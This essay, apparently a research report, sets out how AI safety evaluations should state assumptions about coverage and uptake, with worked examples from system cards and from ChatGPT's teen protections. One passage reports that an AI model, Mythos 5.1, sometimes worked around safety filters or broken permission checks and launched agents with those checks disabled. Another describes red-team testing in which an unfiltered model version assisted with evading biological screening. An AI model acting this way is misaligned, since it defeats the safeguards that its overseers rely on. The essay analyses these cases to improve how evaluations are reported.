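People in the control group may use AI anyway, since it is much easier to get than an experimental drug. The experts suggested monitoring, restricted laptops, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on study laptops, but in exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Blocking AI is right if the baseline is a world without it, but if the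 baseline is present practice, the control group should be free to use whatever people normally use.

The interviews also revealed confusion about what such trials are for. One expert said that studies measure how well people use AI for a task now, while safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it a few years after release. Correcting for uptake is not enough to predict the later effect, because the effect on each user can change too. Suppose the chatbot setting prevents 6 events per 1,000 people who have it on, and 20% of people have it on today. It then prevents 1.2 events per 1,000 people overall. In two years, 40% might have it on, and rescaling would predict 2.4. But if people have learned to get round the setting by then and it prevents only half as many events per user, the overall effect will still be 1.2.

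## Stating the uptake assumption in an evaluation report

Readers can find out that a forecast of 2.4 prevented events was wrong and why only if the original report stated its assumptions about coverage and the effect on each user. An evaluator can present these assumptions in a headline sentence, a list of details and a table of outcomes.

### What the statement contains

Suppose the chatbot setting now covers 20% of users, and the company plans a screen that offers it to the rest. The headline sentence might read:

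> We expect the new screen to raise coverage of the safety setting from 20% to 40% of monthly users by 1 December 2027 (90% range 30% to 55%), which would prevent 1.2 harmful events a month per 1,000 users (range 0.6 to 2.1).

The details then go in a list that readers can check line by line:

| Item | Entry for the chatbot setting |
|---|---|
| Action | Show the screen once to users who lack the setting |
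| Population and unit | Adults who use the chatbot at least once a month, counted as people rather than accounts |
| Meaning of "covered" | The setting is on, in its standard mode, all month |
| Present coverage | 20% on 1 December 2026, from company records; 20% a year later without the screen |
| Expected coverage | 40% on 1 December 2027 (90% range 30% to 55%) |
| Source of the forecast | A pilot of the screen, compared with uptake at similar services |
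| Who adopts | New users of the setting have average risk; the table of outcomes includes an alternative |
| Interference | None, because the harm is accidental and affects only the user |
| Effect per user | 60% fewer harmful events, from a bench test converted to events per user |

The entry for present coverage includes a forecast because coverage might rise even without the screen. The report lists the source so that readers can see whether the expected coverage is based on evidence or on a company target.

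The table shows outcomes at zero, present, forecast and full coverage, so that readers making different decisions can find the comparison they need. The last column shows outcomes if high-risk users, who are a fifth of the total, are half as likely as low-risk users to respond to the screen.

| Coverage | Harmful events per 1,000 users | If high-risk users respond half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.0 | 10.0 |
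| Present, 20% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Expected, low, 30% | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Expected, central, 40% | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Expected, high, 55% | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Full, 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With the less favourable mix of adopters, the central effect falls from 1.2 events prevented to 0.8. The headline range reflects only the uncertainty in coverage, not this possibility. Adding the uncertainty in the setting's effectiveness (a 90% range of 50% to 72% fewer events) would change the headline range only slightly, to between 0.6 and 2.2. An evaluator should still say which uncertainties a range includes.

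The report should also mark which rows are measured. The bench test supplies the rows for zero and full coverage, and the evaluator calculates the others. The company can check the row for present coverage against its own records before forecasting. If the records show 9.2 events per 1,000 instead of 8.8, the people who already have the setting may be mainly low-risk, and the company needs to allow for that in its forecast.

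### Break-even uptake

Break-even uptake is the lowest uptake at which a measure meets its target. An evaluator can calculate it without a forecast, so it is useful when people disagree about how many users will adopt the measure.

Suppose the company wants no more than 8.0 harmful events per 1,000 users. The setting has to prevent another 0.8, and it prevents 6 per 1,000 people who have it on. If adopters have average risk and there is no interference,

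break-even coverage = present coverage + (present rate − target rate) / full-coverage reduction

= 20% + 0.8/6 = 33.3%.

The company can't show the screen to everyone, because some people use old versions of the app. If the screen reaches 60% of all users, none of whom have the setting, then

break-even uptake = (33.3% − 20%) / 60% = 22%.

The forecast of 40% coverage requires 33% of the people who see the screen to accept, with a 90% range of 17% to 58%. The forecast is therefore above the break-even point, but the low end of its range is below it. If forecast errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the company has about an 83% chance of meeting its target.

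The chance depends heavily on who accepts. If high-risk users respond half as often, break-even uptake rises to 33%, the same as the central forecast, so the company has only an even chance of reaching it. For deliberate misuse, interference can raise the break-even point much further. In the earlier case where people try five services at random, the rate falls to 8.0 only when 80% of services have the protection. If protection reduced harm in proportion to coverage, 33% would be enough.

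Sometimes even full uptake isn't enough to meet a target. Full coverage leaves 4.0 events per 1,000, so a company with a target of 3.5 can't reach it by improving the sign-up screen and needs a better setting or a second measure.

### Contraceptives: perfect and typical use

Family planning has long had a simple way to report both how well a method can work and how well it usually does. Standard US estimates give the percentage of women who become pregnant in the first year of using a method, once for people who use it correctly every time and once for its users in general:

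| Method | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pill | 0.3% | 7% |
| Male condom | 2% | 13% |

With perfect use, the pill and the implant are both so reliable that many people would ignore the difference. With typical use, the risk of pregnancy is about 70 times as high with the pill, because a woman has to remember it every day, while an implant works for years after a clinician inserts it. Like the pill, an AI safeguard that asks for approval before every action relies on users' repeated effort more than a default they never notice, which is closer to the implant.

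Safety evaluators could copy the practice of printing the two figures side by side under fixed names. People then see the gap at once and don't have to work out which kind of figure an advertiser chose.

Typical-use rates, however, describe only people who use the method, so they do not account for expected coverage. Of 100 sexually active women who use no contraception, about 85 become pregnant within a year. Suppose a health service offers these women the pill and 30% take it. If they resemble the women who decline, the pregnancy rate across the whole group is 0.3 × 7% + 0.7 × 85%, or about 62%, where 7% is the pill's typical-use rate. The offer lowers the group's rate by about 23 percentage points, compared with about 78 points among the women who accept.

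Researchers also estimate typical use from surveys of what people have already done. A new AI safeguard has no such history, so evaluators have to forecast its expected coverage, with a range and a date.

### Clinical trials: defining the effect first

Drug regulators have a stricter precedent in the guideline E9(R1), which the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies, adopted in 2019. Under E9(R1), researchers define the exact effect a trial is meant to estimate, called the estimand, before they choose a method of analysis. The definition has five parts: the treatments compared, the population, the outcome for each patient, the summary that compares groups, and how to handle "intercurrent events". These are events after treatment begins that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as a patient stopping the drug.

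Users who switch a safeguard off create the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people start the month with the chatbot setting on, and 300 of them turn it off halfway through for reasons unrelated to their risk. E9(R1) describes five ways to treat such events:

- A treatment-policy strategy counts everything that happens, whether or not people keep the setting. There are 4.9 harmful events.
- A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened if nobody had turned it off. There would have been 4.0.
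- A while-on-treatment strategy counts events only while the setting is on. There are 3.4 in 850 person-months, which is again 4.0 per 1,000.
- A composite strategy treats turning the setting off as a failure in itself, so at least 300 people have a bad outcome.
- A principal-stratum strategy looks only at people who would keep the setting on if they had it.

The treatment-policy strategy, which matches the intention-to-treat effect, is the natural choice for a forecast at expected coverage. Average coverage over the month is 85%, so the scaling rule also gives 10 − 0.85 × 6 = 4.9 events.

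Defining the effect before the analysis also works well in safety evaluation. A developer that chooses the definition after seeing the data can report 4.0 or 4.9, whichever suits it. But the five parts of an estimand don't include the share of all patients who will get the drug, so safety evaluators would have to add coverage and an explicit assumption about interference.

### What AI developers report now

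Late-2026 documents from Anthropic and OpenAI contain several parts of such a statement, mainly which safeguards apply and to whom. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two configurations, Fable and Mythos. It says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to all users. Organisations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Mowshowitz (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

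To calculate the coverage level from this, a reader would need to know how usage is split between the two versions. Suppose Mythos had 1% of users but received 10% of all cybersecurity requests. Fable's stricter safeguards would then cover 99% of users but only 90% of the requests that matter most for cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes another way to reach Mythos, the less restricted model. Only vetted users can access Mythos directly, but it also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and suggests fixes. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, so an evaluator who counted only vetted organisations would miss these customers. Their use probably needs its own line in a coverage table, because the product's narrow purpose may make that use less risky.

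The card also states which configuration each evaluation used, which readers need to compare coverage levels. However, one passage describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", while another says it "has no safeguards". The Mythos 5.1 results would reflect partial coverage under the first description and zero coverage under the second.

Coverage can also depend on where people use a model. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the model receives before the user's message) improved how the model handled harmful requests. A business that builds its own product on the model may write different instructions, so the improvement should count only for people who use the model with the claude.ai instructions.

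OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections on safeguards and on the company's internal use of the models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models. That phrase describes the strength of the safeguards but not their coverage.

Coverage can matter a lot when a model has several layers of protection, as an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio compared versions with full protection, with the separate biological filters off, and with neither those filters nor the model's own biological safeguards. Versions with full protection consistently refused requests for help with evading screening. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this,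 OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

The benefit of that correction depends on how often the filters are active. Suppose they cover 99% of such requests and block every request they cover. Of every 1,000 requests, the early version would have answered up to 10 and the updated version none. A test with the filters off would suggest that the correction prevents close to 1,000 answers, while a test with the filters always on would suggest that it prevents none. Estimating the benefit in deployment requires the 99% figure, which neither test provides.

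OpenAI has also described a case in which coverage appears to have been the problem. In an announcement before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It based this judgement on tests run after the incident. If it is right, the safeguards were good enough but were not in force where the incident began. OpenAI also said it would first give a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, then expand defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

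Sometimes a developer provides most of the information an evaluator needs. OpenAI's card for its GPT-Live voice models says that paid users get the larger model by default and free users get a smaller one. It also says that the evaluations let the models pass harder work to other models, as they do in deployment. An evaluator would only have to weight the results by use. If the larger model produced 1 harmful answer per 1,000 and the smaller one 3, and free users accounted for 90% of answers, the weighted average would be 2.8 per 1,000, compared with 2.0 for a simple average of the two results.

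Writers on evaluation have asked for this kind of information before. An explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from studies of how people use a model and the effects of that use. It warns that results are often proxies for the real risk. *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, asks what statistics on deployment and uptake would be needed to link design choices to social harm, and how a transparency report could state a system's expected users. It leaves these questions open, and the template above is one possible answer for safety measures.

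Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers identify the version they tested and the safeguards active during the test. This would remove the ambiguity about Mythos 5.1, but readers still would not know how many requests are subject to the same safeguards after release.

### What the rules require

Anthropic's compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Both require some facts that belong in an uptake assumption, but neither requires a coverage forecast.

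Under SB 53, large developers publish a report when they release a new frontier model, covering its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU code send the European Commission's AI Office a report describing how they expect people to use the model and how safeguards differ between its versions. A developer could satisfy these requirements by describing a strict version and a permissive one, without estimating how much each will be used.

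SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This might deter a developer from inventing a coverage figure, but an optimistic forecast would be hard to challenge. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of very large losses, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so most claims about an optional chatbot setting would fall outside it.

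The simplest change would be to add expected coverage to reports that developers already write. For a filter that runs on every response, one line would be enough. Regulators could require the full template only for measures that customers can refuse or remove.

### How a developer could flatter the figure

A developer that has to report at expected uptake has a reason to forecast high uptake. If the chatbot company predicted 60% coverage, it could announce 2.4 prevented events per 1,000. If coverage then reached only 30%, the true figure would be 0.6, a quarter of what it announced. A company that would rather not build a measure has a reason to forecast low uptake, as with the setting buried in a menu.

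Repeated misses are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than a single forecast that misses its range. A developer whose 90% ranges are accurate should miss about one time in ten, and would miss three or more of ten independent forecasts only about 7% of the time. If a developer missed that many and all the missed forecasts were too high, the likely explanation would be optimism.

Choosing a convenient denominator can make coverage look higher than it is, even if every statement is true. Suppose that of every 1,000 chatbot users, 250 have visited the settings page, including the 200 who turned the setting on. The company could say that 80% of people who visit the page use the setting, although coverage among all users is 20%.

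A denominator can also mislead readers unintentionally. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's responses). The figure covers only monitored activity, so an estimate for all internal activity would also need the share that was monitored and some idea of how the rest differed. The agents with disabled checks also show that software, as well as people, can switch off a safeguard.

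Switching baselines lets a company claim the same benefit twice. The chatbot company might report in its first year that the setting prevents 1.2 events per 1,000 compared with no setting. After coverage rises to 40%, it might report 2.4 on the same basis. A reader who added the two figures would get 3.6, but the total is 2.4, and the second year's work contributed only 1.2. A report can avoid this by using current practice as the baseline for each new decision and giving the comparison with no measure separately.

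A company could also reach its forecast by lowering the standard for counting someone as covered. It might switch on a weak mode for everyone, or count people who had the setting on for a single day. Either would raise reported coverage but prevent few harmful events, so the template defines "covered" before release.

### Checks after release

The developer should finalize its forecast before release and publish it with the system card. If the forecast is commercially sensitive, the developer could give a dated copy to an outside evaluator and publish it later. The forecast must describe the product as launched. SecureBio gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, received updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. A forecast made in October could have described a version that nobody outside the tests used. If the product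 changes after release, the developer should add a new forecast without removing the old one.

On the forecast date, the developer publishes actual coverage, using the same unit and definition as the forecast, and corrects the estimated effect. The correction is easier if the developer withholds the new screen from a small random group of users for the year. Suppose coverage reaches 30% instead of 40%, and the rate of harmful events is 8.6 per 1,000 where the screen is in use and 9.1 per 1,000 in the group without it. The screen therefore prevented 0.5 events per 1,000, less than half of the predicted 1.2.

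The company can also explain most of the error. The actual rate was 1.0 higher than the predicted 7.6. Of that, 0.3 comes from a general rise in harm, since the rate without the screen went from 8.8 to 9.1. Lower coverage accounts for another 0.6. The remaining 0.1 could reflect adopters having less to gain than average, the setting working less well, or chance.

Developers already correct their system cards in public. Anthropic published a dated changelog of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the card's release, including figures labelled "Mythos" that should have said "Fable". OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release with a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests, including that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both companies were correcting descriptions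 of tests they had already run. A coverage correction would come a year or more later, when fewer people are paying attention and the model may have been replaced, so the developer should commit to a date for it in advance.

Readers also need some assurance that the published coverage is accurate. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argue that regulators should require AI companies to give external assessors and vetted researchers access. They want information on who uses AI, how they use it and what harm results. They point out that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers, so governments can collect commercially sensitive information for public purposes.

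Stein and Dunlop also warn that government scanning of people's chats would threaten political freedom. Checking coverage is less intrusive, because an auditor only needs to count how many people use the product and how many have the setting on, and can do so without reading conversations. Checking whether high-risk users are less likely to have the setting on is harder, because somebody has to decide who is high-risk, often from what people wrote. The company could classify users itself and let the auditor test a small sample under strict rules.

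Sometimes the developer doesn't have the data. Stein and Dunlop distinguish the companies that host models from those that build applications on them, and each sees a different part of how people use AI. A developer may not know whether a business customer has added its own filter, and it can't count the people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The coverage statement should then name the organisation that could supply the number, or give a range wide enough to account for users who can't be counted.

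Publishing coverage in too much detail could help attackers, who could use a table of every service or access route without a filter to find an unprotected one. For deliberate misuse, a developer could publish the overall percentage and give the breakdown by route only to regulators and vetted assessors. Accidental harm doesn't require this secrecy, and parents or businesses could use the breakdown to check whether their accounts have the protection.

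## A worked evaluation: protections for teenagers on ChatGPT

OpenAI protects teenagers on ChatGPT in two main ways. It automatically applies stricter settings to accounts that it believes belong to teenagers, and it alerts parents when a teenager may be in danger, but only if parent and child have linked their accounts. Outside testers have examined both protections. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many teenagers each one covers, so an evaluator estimating their effect on all teenagers must assume a number.

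### Automatic settings and optional alerts

OpenAI launched a teen mode for ChatGPT on 18 August 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places users in this mode if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system bases its estimate on signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and the topics of conversation. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes the mode as a collection of settings, filters and features within ordinary ChatGPT, rather than a separate app or model. The mode includes study tools, break reminders and a limit on sensitive content that teenagers can't turn off.

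The alerts are part of the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in 2025. OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux* (2025) explains that a parent and teenager link their accounts when one sends an invitation and the other accepts it. The teenager can later unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then tells the parent. If the company's systems detect that a linked teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, it contacts the parent, unless the parent has opted out.

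OpenAI has since added alerts on other topics. In July it extended them to teenagers whose accounts it closes for violent threats (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). In August it promised alerts about eating disorders, but these started only on 10 September, so their coverage was zero for more than three weeks, even among linked families.

### What the testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The institute's testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before the August launch and half after. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental-health prompts warranted a referral to a crisis line, a professional or a general medical resource. After the launch, ChatGPT gave such a referral for 74% of those 201 prompts.

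Advice to talk to a trusted adult did not count as a referral. ChatGPT gave that advice in 94% of these cases after the launch, up from 87% before. It also generally refused to provide methods of self-harm or to take part in romantic roleplay.

Referrals had been slightly more common before the launch, at 77%. With 201 prompts, chance could easily account for a fall of three percentage points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 33% to 23% in the share of answers that named a crisis hotline. But the institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so neither fall is clearly due to the teen mode.

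To check the alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts with ages set in the teens and linked each one to a parent account before starting a conversation. They then posed as teenagers in crisis and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

Four alerts did arrive during the institute's other tests, which lasted weeks. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch came within an hour. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, and that a teenager's first disclosure may go unnoticed however serious it is.

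### OpenAI's explanation for the missing alerts

OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours. A spokesperson said that most of the testing may have finished before that happened, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* (Nair, 2026), citing Engadget, reports that OpenAI also said a technical issue may have delayed alerts.

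The company told the institute that the accounts needed to be linked for about three hours, and updated a help page to include this. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for longer and others had not. It stood by its interpretation but did not report how many accounts were in each group.

That number would help settle the dispute. Suppose alerts worked for half of all linked teenagers in a crisis. The chance of seeing no alerts would be about 3% if five of the test accounts had active links, and 25% if two did. These figures assume the accounts were independent, but a single technical fault could have blocked alerts on all of them. In that case, even a dozen accounts would provide little evidence about how alerts normally work.

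The institute's example of an alert about suicide or self-harm also casts some doubt on its explanation. The alert is from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so unless testers had used that account earlier, it had only a few days of history, not weeks. A delay in linking would explain this alert at least as well. Repeating the experiment on accounts linked for a full day could distinguish between the two explanations.

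The Youth AI Safety Institute's funders include philanthropies and companies, some of which make products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Nair reports that one of them is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI's for-profit company. Despite this possible reason for leniency, the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called for OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The institute says it has full editorial independence.

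### From test accounts to all teenagers

In most of these tests, the accounts were in the teen mode because the testers had registered them with teenage ages. The tests can show how ChatGPT treats a teenager who has the protections, but not how many teenagers have them. ChatGPT could score perfectly even if half of all teenagers had registered as adults.

The institute tested that possibility with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in which they talked about middle school, puberty and summer camps, and said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen mode.

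OpenAI says its system deliberately looks for several signals and can take up to two weeks, according to *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). In the meantime, users get some extra protection, though less than in the teen mode. The seven-day test shows that some users who present themselves as 13 can go a week without the full settings, but it can't rule out a later switch. It also can't show what share of teenagers registered as adults OpenAI eventually identifies, because the accounts were few, new and operated by testers rather than teenagers.

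The assessment also has no zero-coverage result for the teen settings, because both rounds of crisis testing used accounts registered to teenagers, which OpenAI already gave extra protection before August. The change from 77% to 74% therefore compares an older set of teen protections with a newer one. To measure how much the settings help compared with having none, testers would need to run the same prompts on adult accounts during the same weeks.

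Finally, the test prompts may not match what teenagers ask. This could reconcile the fall in hotline referrals with OpenAI's statement to Fried that its larger-scale data show an increase in hotlines displayed to users under 18. In the institute's tests, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. In a hypothetical mix of real crisis conversations, with 60% about suicide and self-harm and 40% about substance use, the overall share would have risen from 54% to 69%. OpenAI might also have measured the number of hotlines displayed rather than the share of crisis conversations that included one.

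OpenAI's other published figures have similar gaps. According to Geo News, the company found that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. That figure leaves out long conversations in which no reminder appeared, and the institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. It also does not measure the reminder's effect, because some users would have stopped within five minutes without one.

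### Oregon's complaint about optional linking

*AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) announced on 17 November that Oregon's attorney general was suing OpenAI for $2.035 billion. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety for children. No court has ruled on its claims.

Nair reports that Oregon's complaint quotes an OpenAI help page saying that parents can "optionally link accounts". Oregon argues that a teenager can therefore use ChatGPT without any parent being able to receive alerts. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm the parental consent its rules require, and that teenagers can easily bypass the teen version's safeguards. KRDO reports that Florida, in an earlier lawsuit, also objected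 that OpenAI does not require linked accounts.

OpenAI calls its protections for teenagers industry-leading. It doesn't dispute that linking accounts is optional, since its announcement offers alerts only to "parents with linked teen accounts". The disagreement is over whether OpenAI gave parents a misleading impression of their children's protection. That is a legal question, but the share of teenagers with linked accounts would help show how much the optional design matters in practice.

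The complaint adds little independent evidence on whether the alerts work. Nair describes the Common Sense Media assessment as the state's main evidence for how the teen version performs, so an evaluator should not count the assessment and the complaint as separate findings.

### How many alerts would reach parents

An evaluator can still calculate the effect under stated assumptions. Consider 1,000 teenagers who each have a crisis conversation with ChatGPT in a given month. All the following values are illustrative: 70% of the teenagers have the teen settings, 10% of those have a linked parent account, and half of the linked cases trigger an alert. Suppose also that only accounts in the teen mode can be linked, and count at most one alert per teenager. The number of alerts is then

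1,000 × 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 35.

If all 1,000 teenagers had the teen settings and a linked account, there would be 500 alerts. In this example, 70% of the teenagers have the settings, but only 7% have a linked account.

The share of linked accounts is the most uncertain of the three values. In August, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the number of linked accounts among the things OpenAI had not disclosed, and no published figure has turned up since. Fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision in 2022, so 10% could be too high. The table shows results for a wide range of shares.

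| Share linked, among teenagers with teen settings | Linked teenagers per 1,000 | Alerts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 70 | 35 |
| 50% | 350 | 175 |
| 100% | 700 | 350 |
| Every teenager has the settings and a link | 1,000 | 500 |

If 10% are linked now and a campaign could raise this to 50%, its population intervention effect would be 140 more alerts per 1,000. Other improvements would add less at the present level of linking. Making alerts work in 90% of linked cases instead of 50% would add 28, and extending the teen settings from 70% to 90% of teenagers would add 10.

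The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that OpenAI could require teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's. If nobody changed their behaviour, this would produce 350 alerts. But some teenagers might register as adults to avoid the requirement. If the share with teen settings fell from 70% to 50%, there would be 250 alerts, still far more than 35, but 200 in every 1,000 teenagers would have lost the automatic protections. An evaluation of mandatory linking therefore has to cover both alerts and automatic protections.

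Linking may also be less common among the teenagers who need it most. A teenager hiding a problem from a parent has a reason to decline the invitation. If 10% of all teenagers with the settings were linked but only 5% of those in crisis were, there would be 17.5 alerts instead of 35.

The third assumption, that half of linked cases trigger an alert, depends on whether we count prompts or teenagers. One of the institute's accounts received two alerts after testers sent 251 prompts that warranted a referral. The alert rate was under 1% per prompt but 100% per teenager, because the account represented one imaginary teenager whose parent was alerted. Counting teenagers makes more sense here, since a parent needs only one timely warning. But testers used that account far more heavily than an ordinary teenager would, so it is poor evidence that half of real cases would trigger an alert.

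### Alerts sent and harms prevented

OpenAI would need further evidence to estimate how many injuries or deaths the 35 alerts prevented. A parent may not see an alert, or may see it too late. Neither of the two alerts after the launch gave the time of the conversation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the controls do not let parents read a teenager's chats, so parents can't look up the time themselves.

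Some parents will already know about the problem, and some teenagers would have been safe without any intervention. OpenAI also accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm. An alert might put a teenager in more danger if it goes to an abusive parent, such as the father of one of the institute's test characters. Teenagers who know about the alerts may take their problems to another chatbot.

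If one alert in 20 led a parent to prevent an injury, the 35 alerts would prevent fewer than two. Nobody has measured how often alerts do this. Withholding alerts from linked families to measure it would be hard to justify, but OpenAI could randomly vary how prominently it invites families to link. Researchers could then survey both groups about teenagers' wellbeing and whether they got help. Serious injuries are rare, so the study would have to be very large to detect an effect on them.

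### Two headline statements

With the values above, an evaluator could publish one statement for full coverage and another for expected coverage, followed by the details in the reporting template:

If every teenager had the teen settings and a linked parent account, ChatGPT would send alerts about 500 of every 1,000 teenagers who have a crisis conversation in a month.

We assume that 70% of these teenagers have the teen settings and that 10% of those are linked. ChatGPT would then send alerts about 35 of every 1,000 teenagers. That number would be 3.5 if 1% were linked and 175 if 50% were.

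Both statements are about the number of alerts, not about harm. The second uses "assume" rather than "expect" because no data support the 10%. An evaluator could not yet write a similar pair for the effect of the teen settings on crisis referrals because there is no result for accounts without those settings.

OpenAI could replace the assumptions by releasing the following data:

| Assumption | Data needed |
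|---|---|
| 70% have teen settings | The number of accounts in the teen mode, and the error rate of age prediction among users whose real ages are known |
| 10% of those are linked | The number of active links on a stated date, minus those where the parent has opted out of alerts |
| Linking is as common in a crisis as otherwise | The share of teenagers with flagged conversations who have a linked account |
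| Half of linked cases trigger an alert | The share of linked teenagers in crisis whose parents got an alert, based on clinicians' review of a random sample that includes unflagged conversations |
| Alerts arrive in time | The delay between the first serious disclosure and the alert, including the slowest cases |

Measuring the first row requires help from outside the company, because OpenAI's records show a teenager it mistakes for an adult as an adult. Researchers could recruit teenagers with their parents' consent and check which mode their accounts are in. Measuring the fourth row requires people to read sensitive conversations, so it needs strict privacy rules. OpenAI should be able to produce the second row from its account records alone. That figure would narrow the estimate the most, because the number of alerts varies fiftyfold between the lowest and highest linking rates in the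 second headline statement.
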